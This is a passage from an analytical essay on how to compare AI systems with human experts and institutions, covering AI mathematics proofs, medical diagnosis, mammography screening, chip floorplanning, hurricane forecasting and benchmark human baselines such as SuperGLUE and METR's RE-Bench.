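An earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August 2026, offers a rough comparison. Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but found a new result along the way. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the result raised a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%, and that Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. A proof came three months later. The difference might be due to Alpöge's guidance, a stronger model, more computing or luck, and one failure followed by one success is too little evidence to distinguish these explanations.

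The proof also relies on much earlier mathematics. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that, on a very early look, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory to other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. No mathematician in 1926 could have assembled this proof. The relevant human competitor is therefore the mathematics profession of recent years, with the same literature available, and nobody knows how much longer it would have needed to find a proof.

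Mathematicians use AI too. According to Epoch, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. AI is becoming part of what mathematicians can do, just as AI traders can move a market price. Until very recently, "everyone who has tried" was an almost purely human baseline for the Riemann hypothesis, but it won't be for problems still open in 2030.

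### Proof and understanding

Many mathematicians want a proof to explain why the theorem is true, as well as provide certainty, and the contest between humans and AI on that objective is still undecided. Alpöge released the proof without a written paper and without fully understanding it himself. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called this release "frankly completely outrageous". Persiflage disagrees, arguing that a proof no longer needs an author who understands it and that throwing a correct one away would make no sense.

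People have started to work out the ideas with help from AI. Rubinstein used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the proof for the original hypothesis. The unfinished guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. On 25 November, a 76,000-line version of the Lean proof appeared. It is less than half a percent of the original length, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it too. Much of the first version was evidently unnecessary, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read the argument.

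Persiflage suggests that Alpöge literally discovered the proof, like someone who finds a book in an endless library. After a reader criticised the comparison, Persiflage agreed that it gives Alpöge too little agency and admitted not knowing how to judge his achievement. The comparison is also unfair to Claude, because finding the right book in a library of every possible text would be an extraordinary feat of optimization.

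### A human proof on the same day?

A finished human proof would have changed the comparison. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described it as "all human, with no AI" and said it was looking good so far. Conrad had been reading it for months, and the plan had been to polish it for a year before announcing it.

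The draft is 940 pages long and took about twelve years. Within about eight hours, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news agency, describes a possible error in a key calculation and another step that doesn't follow. The part meant to reach the final conclusion contained only placeholder text, without the statement or proof of the central theorem. Masullo said the mathematics was complete and only the writing remained, but he also said that he knew of many errors and that the paper was not fit to submit. Conrad said a major revision was under way.

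Persiflage doubted the claim for a different reason, having heard rumours since about 2017 that Masullo had proofs of several of the greatest open problems in number theory. Persiflage gave little weight to the AI reports because ChatGPT often raises serious-sounding objections to errors that are easy to fix. That caution is reasonable for the suspected errors but doesn't apply to the missing theorem. The draft was not a proof as of late November 2026, so it doesn't show that people could have settled the question without AI.

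If Masullo finishes the revision, the AI's lead over the profession on this problem would shrink from an unknown number of years to the time the revision took. But the corrected version would no longer be a clean test of unaided human ability, because AI models have already helped find errors in the earlier version and Masullo can now look up a complete proof of the same result.

### Yang–Mills and the people behind a result

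In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. This answers half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that the AI solved the Yang–Mills problem, although mathematical physicists had failed for decades to prove existence alone.

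OpenAI asked outside experts to assess the proof before its release. The committee's November report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that the hard part was checking that the theorem proved was the theorem announced, since a computer can check the logic. OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

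People had agreed on the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis beforehand, but for Yang–Mills, experts had to help define the objective after the AI had finished. So the profession the AI was compared with also judged its result. If the experts had been less careful, everyone might have credited the AI with a slightly different theorem from the one it had proved.

It supplied much of the material as well. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's submission didn't properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that OpenAI's September announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, had also caused a dispute over credit. Missing citations are unfair to the people left out, and they also distort the measurement of what the AI achieved.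 If earlier researchers had already done 80% of the work toward a proof, the AI did the last 20%, but a reader who doesn't know about them will credit it with the whole proof.

Human proofs also rest on earlier work, so relying on the literature doesn't make an AI result any less superhuman. A fair comparison would give both sides the same literature and see who gets further. The Yang–Mills case roughly fits this description, since the earlier work was available to every physicist and none had completed the proof.

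The Yang–Mills theorem is only part of what OpenAI submitted. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes it as a subproblem within a larger result about the theory of quarks and possible completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues released the remaining material unassessed, with a list of its known problems. It would be premature to count the results in that material as wins over the profession.

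### Successes without a denominator

A list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate. OpenAI's 377 results would be a 38% success rate if the company had tried 1,000 problems and 0.4% if it had tried 100,000. Both would be impressive, but at 38% a mathematician could give the system a problem they care about with a reasonable chance of getting an answer. At 0.4%, it would almost always fail on that problem and would be useful mainly to someone who didn't mind which problems it solved.

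The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis became public because it had produced something else of value. An attempt that produced nothing might never have been reported. People's failures usually go unreported too, but a company can make thousands of attempts in a week and choose which to announce. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this selection bias by naming its 68 problems and fixing the budget beforehand, so the failures will count too.

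AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the new program automatically and builds on the best versions. DeepMind reported how many open mathematics problems it tried (more than 50) as well as how many succeeded. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of the problems, improved on it in about 20% and fell short on the remaining 5% or so. A program could score each attempt at these problems, so the percentages don't apply to mathematics as a whole.

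Even the best result anyone has published can be a weak baseline if few people have tried to beat it recently. One of AlphaEvolve's problems compares the number of distinct sums a set of numbers can produce with the number of distinct differences. Progress means raising a certain exponent, and the record had stood at 1.14465 since 2007 when AlphaEvolve raised it to 1.1584. Later the same month, Robert Gerbicz reached 1.173050 without using AI, a slightly larger step than AlphaEvolve's, and Fan Zheng soon raised the record to 1.173077. People had been capable of beating the 2007 record by a wide margin, but apparently nobody had tried hard enough until AlphaEvolve drew attention to the problem.

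Improvements also vary greatly in size, and a table of wins and losses would give AlphaEvolve the same credit for a tiny improvement as for a major advance. On an Erdős problem about overlapping sets, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve reduced the best known bound only from 0.380927 to 0.380924. In January 2026 another AI system, TTT-Discover, reduced it to 0.380876, a gain 16 times as large.

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result also depended on the exact objective. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids with four rows and four columns) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. But a method from 1970 needs only 46 when the order of multiplying two entries doesn't matter, as with complex numbers. Unlike AlphaEvolve's method, it can't be applied repeatedly to multiply much larger matrices, so the two methods hold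 records for different tasks.

### Expert readers and PaperQA2

Discovery also requires finding out what is already known. In 2024 the research laboratory FutureHouse claimed "superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge" for PaperQA2, an AI system that searches scientific papers and answers questions from them. One test used multiple-choice questions about details that appear in the body of a biology paper but not in its abstract. The human baseline came from nine people who had a doctorate in biology or a related science, or were working towards one. Both they and PaperQA2 could decline to answer a question.

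| | Correct, as a share of questions answered | Correct, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 85.2% | 66.0% |
| Human readers | 73.8% | 67.7% |

PaperQA2 was clearly ahead on the first measure and about level on the second. The figures imply that, out of 100 questions, it answered about 77 and got 11 wrong, while the readers answered about 92 and got 24 wrong. PaperQA2 wins by about 55 points to 44 if each wrong answer cancels out a right one, but the readers win by about 68 to 66 if wrong answers carry no penalty. Whether PaperQA2 is superhuman on this test therefore depends on how serious a mistake is, and mistakes are more serious in a drug trial than in a pub quiz.

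The working conditions may have affected the readers' mistakes. They had about a week, could use any online tools and the journals their institutions subscribed to, and earned between $3 and $12 per question depending on their performance. FutureHouse asked them to answer as many questions correctly as possible. Someone with that goal should guess when unsure, because declining never counts as a correct answer. Guessing raises the share of all questions answered correctly but lowers the share of answers that are correct, which is the measure on which PaperQA2 beat the readers. If they had lost money for mistakes, they would probably have declined more often, and the gap might have been smaller.

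Nine readers is also a small sample, and a biologist who can read any paper in the field is not necessarily an expert on its subject. Someone who had studied one protein for ten years would know many of the answers about it without searching, though they might do no better than the others on the rest. In its other main comparison, FutureHouse used PaperQA2 to write articles about human genes, and expert graders found them more accurate on average than the existing Wikipedia articles. Volunteers write Wikipedia articles in their spare time, often without specialist knowledge of the gene, and nobody had asked them to produce the best summary they could. A specialist paid to spend a month on the task would have been a much stronger competitor.

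## When should the comparison be with an institution and its tools?

Expert work rarely comes from one person with nothing to consult. A patient with a puzzling illness sees a generalist, who looks things up, orders tests and refers the patient to a specialist. Chip designers work in teams with expensive software, and hurricane forecasters compare many computer models before they publish a track. An AI system that took over this work would replace some or all of these people and tools. Testing it against a professional without colleagues, references or software can therefore make it look much better than it would be in use.

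### Doctors without references

In 2025 Microsoft announced a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, that was four times as accurate as experienced doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests step by step, and a language model with the full case file supplied the results. A diagnosis counted as correct if it was close enough to the published one that treatment would be largely the same.

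| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model by itself | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, and the best got 41% right. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set, so the difference in cases didn't inflate the gap.

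The working conditions probably lowered the physicians' performance. Seventeen of the physicians were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The physicians had no time limit but spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

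Nori and colleagues defend the ban on outside help because the cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-generated summaries, and the test was meant to measure the physicians' own ability. These are good reasons to keep the physicians off the open web, but they don't explain why the physicians couldn't have had a closed library of textbooks or a specialist colleague who hadn't seen the case. Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this, calling the physicians' score a "first-order approximation" and asking whether to compare the AI with one doctor or with a hospital-like team of generalists and specialists.

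Nobody measured how such a team would do. In one sense it would score close to 100%, because the correct answer to each case is the journal's published diagnosis, which doctors had already worked out, as with the problems in FrontierMath. But that score overstates how well hospitals do, since an unsolved case would make a poor teaching example, and the original doctors had a real patient and far more than 12 minutes. A hospital's fair score is therefore somewhere between 20% and 100%, a range too wide to show whether MAI-DxO would beat it.

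On the AI side, MAI-DxO simulates a team by having one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible illnesses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work. The most accurate setting runs several of these panels and has another panel choose the final answer. The panels explain little of the gap in accuracy between the AI and the human doctors, because o3 scored 78.6% without any panel, but they made a large difference to cost. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 pursued a diagnosis of antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. If dividing the work helps a language model this much,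 it is strange to compare it with doctors who had to work alone.

The test also included no healthy patients, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A system that always suggests a rare diagnosis would do better on these cases than in an ordinary clinic.

A lone generalist is still a sensible baseline for some purposes. Nori and colleagues mention clinicians in remote and under-resourced places, where a patient's alternative to the AI may be a single doctor, though even that doctor could probably use a phone to get help.

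### Two radiologists and a conference

Breast cancer screening shows much more clearly what an institution adds, because programmes record each step. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the usual procedure in the German programme and many others. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then decide the doubtful ones.

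*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of more than 250,000 mammograms, compared the first radiologist's readings with those of the full screening procedure. The first radiologist caught 63.7% of cancers and the full procedure caught 73.9%, with almost no difference in false alarms. An AI system that caught 70% with the same false alarm rate would outperform the first radiologist but not the full procedure.

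*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies comparing AI systems with radiologists. In studies where the radiologists read a set of test images, the AI systems were clearly better. Given one randomly chosen image with cancer and one without, the AI would rank the image with cancer as more suspicious 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the radiologists. But when researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made during real screening, the two did about equally well. One likely reason is that radiologists in a test session lack some of the support they have at work, such as a second reading by a colleague.

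The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, and radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. Because AI-supported screening detected a larger share of cancers and used less of radiologists' scarce time, we can compare the two methods without deciding how many hours of that time one more detected cancer is worth.

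In these percentages, a cancer counts as missed if it appears between one screening and the next. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Combined with the percentages, this implies that about 1.6 per 1,000 appeared between screenings with AI and 1.8 without. So screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a more hopeful interpretation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

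A health service can learn much more from MASAI's gap of seven percentage points than from Microsoft's gap of sixty, because MASAI's baseline was double reading, which the service would otherwise use. MASAI doesn't show that AI is better than radiologists, though, because it compared two screening programmes staffed by radiologists, one of which used AI. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it gave the radiologists advice.

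Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing the software by itself, though radiologists in a consensus conference still reviewed the mammograms that the software flagged. Reading by AI alone led to roughly as many detected cancers as reading by two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.04).

Standard institutional practice also differs between countries. In South Korea's programme one radiologist reads each mammogram, so a Korean study compared AI support with single reading and found that AI support led to the detection of 13.8% more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the Korean and Swedish results, because the studies addressed different questions.

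### The dispute over chip floorplans

A chip's floorplan fixes the positions of its large components, called macros. Poor positions lengthen the wires, waste power and slow the chip. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) presented a Google program that learns to place macros by trial and error. The paper reported that in under six hours the program produced floorplans "superior or comparable" to those that human engineers took months to make. Google now calls the program AlphaChip, and Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes its layouts as "superhuman".

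Google's human baseline for AlphaChip was already an institution. The engineers who design its AI chips (TPUs) had spent several months improving their floorplans with a commercial design tool, and Google had used the results in a real chip. AlphaChip's floorplans took up less area on four of the five sections tested, had shorter wires on three, and used less power on three. Most differences were a few per cent or less, but one section shrank by 16%. Mirhoseini and colleagues also compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, an academic program that ran in under an hour on one processor but produced unusable layouts for three of the five sections. They published no comparison with a commercial program that places macros automatically.

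Critics focused on that gap. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) used two separate evaluations to argue that Google's method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old algorithm that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that neither evaluation was sound. They wrote that Markov had co-written one without disclosing it, and that a Google committee had found that its experiments didn't support its conclusions. They also wrote that the other, by academic researchers, had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other chip designs. They compared this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. By their account, the academic evaluation also used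 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested chips made with older technology.

This was a fair objection to the first round of tests, and the academic researchers ran a second. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, about ten times as many collecting processes as the first round, and twice the recommended length of training. It also added designs in a modern 7-nanometre technology. The table shows the results for one processor design, BlackParrot. Lower is better in every column.

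| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length | Total timing shortfall | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | Under 12 hours of work |

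This version of BlackParrot uses an old technology, but the methods came in the same order for wire length on the 7-nanometre version.

The first column explains much of the dispute. Measuring a finished layout properly can take days, so AlphaChip trains on a quick estimate called the proxy cost. It was superhuman by this measure, beating the human experts in all nine designs in the main comparison. But the experts did better in five of the six larger designs on measurements of the finished layouts, which are what a chip company cares about. Cheng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between proxy cost and these measurements among good layouts. Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by pointing out that training targets are often only weakly correlated with the real goal, as when language models learn by guessing the next word.

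Some results favored AlphaChip. It had a smaller total timing shortfall than simulated annealing in more than half of the nine designs. On the smallest processor, it did better than the human experts on some measures and worse on others.

Goldie and colleagues also objected that the commercial software in the first evaluation came out years after AlphaChip, and that its developers might have copied AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried a version from 2019. On one 7-nanometre design, it produced a layout with 13% shorter wires than AlphaChip's but somewhat worse timing.

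In May 2020, Google ran its own blind study comparing AlphaChip with commercial software on 20 sections of a TPU. Engineers ranked the layouts without knowing which method had made them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. It produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts. This comparison matters most for Google, but Goldie and colleagues don't name the products or publish the layouts because, they say, standard software licences prohibit public comparisons.

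They also point to its use in production. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. An engineering team responsible for a multi-billion-dollar product would be unlikely to accept bad layouts to help a research paper. But the number of accepted layouts doesn't show how often the engineers preferred something else, or how much worse the alternative would have been.

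Both sides have something at stake. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the work on AlphaChip, Markov worked for a company that sells competing tools, and Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce. Each side also says the other has withheld material needed to check the results. Cheng and colleagues wrote that Google's data and code were still not fully available in November 2025, and Goldie and colleagues had asked more than ten times for files behind the critics' test designs.

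Both sets of results could be right. Practice on 20 sections of Google's chips may help AlphaChip a lot with other sections of Google's chips and very little with anyone else's. If so, AlphaChip may be better than Google's design team at placement on Google's chips, though only Google can verify that. The evidence from public designs doesn't support calling it superhuman at chip placement in general.

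### Hurricanes and the official forecast

Weather forecasters check their work every day, so they are unusually easy to compare with AI. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a physics-based model that other forecasters have long treated as the benchmark. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a model trained on past weather data, was more accurate than the Centre's main forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast lead time.

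That was a contest between two computer models. The US National Hurricane Center provides an institutional baseline, because its forecasters publish an official forecast of each storm's track and strength every six hours. They study physics-based models, statistical models and averages of several models, and then use their own judgement. They first used AI models in real time in 2025.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the Center's own account of that season. The table shows the average distance, in nautical miles, between the predicted and actual positions of storms. Google DeepMind's entry is the average of many runs of its hurricane model.

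| Hours ahead | 24 | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| European Centre | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
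| European Centre | 35.1 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 99.8 | 136.1 |

DeepMind's model beat the European Centre's at every range in both oceans. The official forecast was a stronger baseline, and on average the official forecast also beat the European Centre's model at every range. Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly" outperformed the official forecast in the Atlantic up to 72 hours ahead, but DeepMind's error at 72 hours was 18% smaller, which is more than a slight difference. In the eastern Pacific, its error was 27% smaller at 96 hours.

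The Center did better at predicting how strong storms would get. Its forecasts were about level with DeepMind's in the Atlantic and more accurate at every range in the eastern Pacific. From 2023 to 2025, it also detected more cases of rapid strengthening than the models did, and such storms can surprise coastal towns. Because the Center forecasts strength and size as well as tracks, and also issues the warnings, better track forecasts alone don't show that the AI has overtaken the institution.

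The AI was ahead on tracks again in 2026. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the official forecast and every other publicly available model in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports these figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center.

### The institution on both sides

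Forecasters could consult DeepMind's model before publishing the official forecast, so the model beat a forecast that already drew on it, not an AI-free baseline. As with the market prices on ForecastBench, copying would often have worked better. If the Center had copied DeepMind's Atlantic tracks in 2025, its error at 72 hours would have been 18% smaller. But it was the model's first season, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would be the best model. The Center also values forecasts that don't swing back and forth every six hours, because people plan evacuations around them, and copying any single model might have made the forecasts harder to keep steady.

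The AI depends on the institutions even more heavily. Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that models like DeepMind's learn patterns from historical records, and Google's engineers worked closely with scientists from the Center and Colorado State University to build theirs. GraphCast learned from the European Centre's reconstruction of several decades of weather, and it starts each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that a weather agency has to supply. A weather agency could replace its physics-based forecast with a learned model, but it would still need its satellites, aircraft and data processing to produce that estimate.

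After each storm, the Center also determines the track the storm took and scores every forecast against that record. It is therefore a competitor, a supplier of data and the judge. There is no sign that this favours the official forecast, and the published tables show DeepMind winning. But "AI against the Hurricane Center" describes the contest poorly, because the Center contributed to both sides.

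### When there is only one institution

The best guide to the reference class is what people would rely on without the AI system. For a governor who has to order an evacuation, that is the official forecast, and for a woman invited to screening in Sweden, it is double reading. A lone professional is the right comparison if the professional works alone or if the claim is only about individual skill. Microsoft's result supports a claim about individual skill, that its system diagnoses rare and difficult cases far better than a generalist can from memory.

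There may be only one institution to compare an AI with, which limits what the comparison can show. An evaluator can test a hundred radiologists and report that an AI beat 61 of them, but the United States has only one National Hurricane Center, so there is no percentile to report and no difference between the average, best and worst centre. The Center's score also doesn't show what a differently run centre with the same budget would have achieved.

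The comparison above includes 103 Atlantic forecasts for 72 hours ahead, but they provide less evidence than 103 independent forecasts would. They came from about a dozen storms, and two forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same direction. One unusual hurricane can therefore shift the average for a season. DeepMind's lead in 2026 adds more evidence than more forecasts from 2025 would.

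The institution's own past can serve as a second baseline if someone adjusts for how difficult each season was. The Center does this with a simple statistical model called CLIPER5, which uses a storm's current motion and the typical behaviour of past storms but knows nothing about the present state of the atmosphere. The skill of a forecast is

skill = 100 × (CLIPER5's error − forecast's error)/CLIPER5's error

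From 2020 to 2024, before the Center used AI models in real time, its official Atlantic forecasts for 72 hours ahead had a skill of 69.6%. On the 2025 forecasts in the table, CLIPER5's average error was 293.5 nautical miles, which gives the official forecast a skill of 72% and DeepMind's model 77%. By this measure, DeepMind's model had a larger lead over the Center's pre-AI forecasts than over its 2025 forecasts. This adjustment is rough, because CLIPER5's errors explained only 40% of the year-to-year variation in the official errors at 72 hours between 1990 and 2009.

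Another solution is to randomise the work instead of the institution. MASAI randomly assigned each woman in one screening programme to one of two ways of reading her mammogram. This design gives a clean comparison inside that programme, though it can't show what would happen in a country with less experienced radiologists. The design is harder to use where an institution has to give one public answer. The Hurricane Center can't issue two official forecasts for the same storm, but a few of its forecasters could prepare a private forecast without seeing those from the AI models, and the Center could score it at the end of the season.

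## What must be held equal between people and machines?

Even when an evaluator has chosen the right people or institution, the working conditions can decide who wins. For example, the physicians in Microsoft's study had no reference books, and allowing them might have raised the physicians' score a lot. The table lists eight conditions that can reverse a ranking.

| Condition | Equal terms | When equal terms are the wrong aim |
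|---|---|---|
| Time | Both sides have the same deadline | The user can wait, so slow work costs nothing |
| Money | Both sides can spend the same total on wages, computing and experiments | Something else is scarcer than money, such as qualified people |
| Attempts | Both sides can submit the same number of answers | Checking an answer is cheap and wrong ones do no harm |
| Tools | Both sides can use the same software and references | In practice, one side would work without them |
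| Information | Both sides know the same facts about the task | The system would replace someone who already knows the project |
| Practice | Both sides see the same number of examples beforehand | The claim concerns finished skill, however each side acquired it |
| Motivation | Both sides have a reason to keep trying for the same score | The claim concerns an ordinary working day |
| Coordination | Both sides can divide the work and share results | The claim concerns one person's ability |

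### Underpaid people and underrated machines

Several of these went wrong at once in SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English comprehension. By 2023 the leading AI systems had beaten the human score on six of the ten. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked into where the human scores came from. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

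On most of the tests, the systems answered every question but the people answered only a sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89% and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. But the people answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test. Their score therefore has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the system's lead could easily be luck.

People's pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading test to $23.75 on others, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap between people and machines. People who got any practice typically saw 20 or 30 examples, while developers had trained the systems on large sets of similar questions. Some answer keys were also wrong. One marked "mass of the object" correct and "the object's mass" incorrect. A system can learn an answer key's recurring errors from its training examples,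 but a person who reads the question carefully will lose the point.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had good evidence for or against superhuman language understanding. They recommend training and paying people properly, and publishing each person's answers so that others can calculate the average, best and worst scores.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone described the opposite mistake, underrating a machine because the test stopped it from showing what it could do. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does. For example, babies watching a puppet show stare longer at an object that floats without support. Evidently they expect things to fall, and they drop their toys just because their hands are clumsy.

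One remedy is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes too small for people to see can make a program label a picture of a cat as a dog. When researchers made programs view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes that still fooled them added doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly made the same mistake. Researchers can also give people a machine's limitation. A program that calls a meaningless pattern a "crossword puzzle" has to pick from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to pick from such labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict. Sometimes people and machines need different materials, just as psychology experiments reward rats with water and adults with money.

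A fair test can also confirm a difference. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language in case its vocal tract was the only obstacle to speech, and it still never learned the grammar. Burden makes a similar point about validity with a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read, so the score doesn't measure its intelligence. Critics can also hold machines to an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Measuring how real people perform can correct this bias.

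Firestone was writing about image classifiers that failed in strange ways. AI systems now outscore people on many tests, and the limits that matter are often human ones, such as slow typing, tiredness and poor memory. A psychologist comparing reasoning should remove these limits by allowing notes and more time, but a company deciding who should do a job should leave them in, because it pays for every hour.

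Human baselines have improved since SuperGLUE, though unevenly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its testers as skilled professionals with about five years' experience. But in a July study of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), METR (2026) noted that most good benchmarks of AI research ability still have no human score, or only one, at eight or 40 hours.

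### Budget curves

A budget curve shows how performance changes with the budget, which a single human score cannot do. METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, shows why this matters. It has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts and could use language models.

With two hours each, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high. The 32 hours were split across separate attempts and only the best one counted, so the human baseline at that point was a nominal group. These results are from 2024, and today's agents are far stronger.

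The agents would have looked superhuman if tested only at two hours and mediocre if tested only at 32, because people overtook them somewhere between two and eight hours. A manager who knows this crossing point can also decide whether to give a particular job to agents or people, which wouldn't be possible from their scores at a single time budget.

METR uses a model of apple-picking to explain why the curves cross. An agent quickly finds most of the kinds of improvement within its reach, so even if it beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it a second time won't double the gain. People are slower but can find more kinds of improvement, so they overtake the agent on larger budgets.

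METR's July study measured a crossing point in dollars, which it calls the "expenditure horizon". It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated the human cost of a further 1% speed-up at about $2,500, based on interviews with two top contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work involved. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each. Two made no real progress, and the best, Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1.5%.

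The human side is the least certain part of this comparison. The table shows how the crossing point moves if the assumed human cost is wrong.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's crossing point | GPT-5.5's crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

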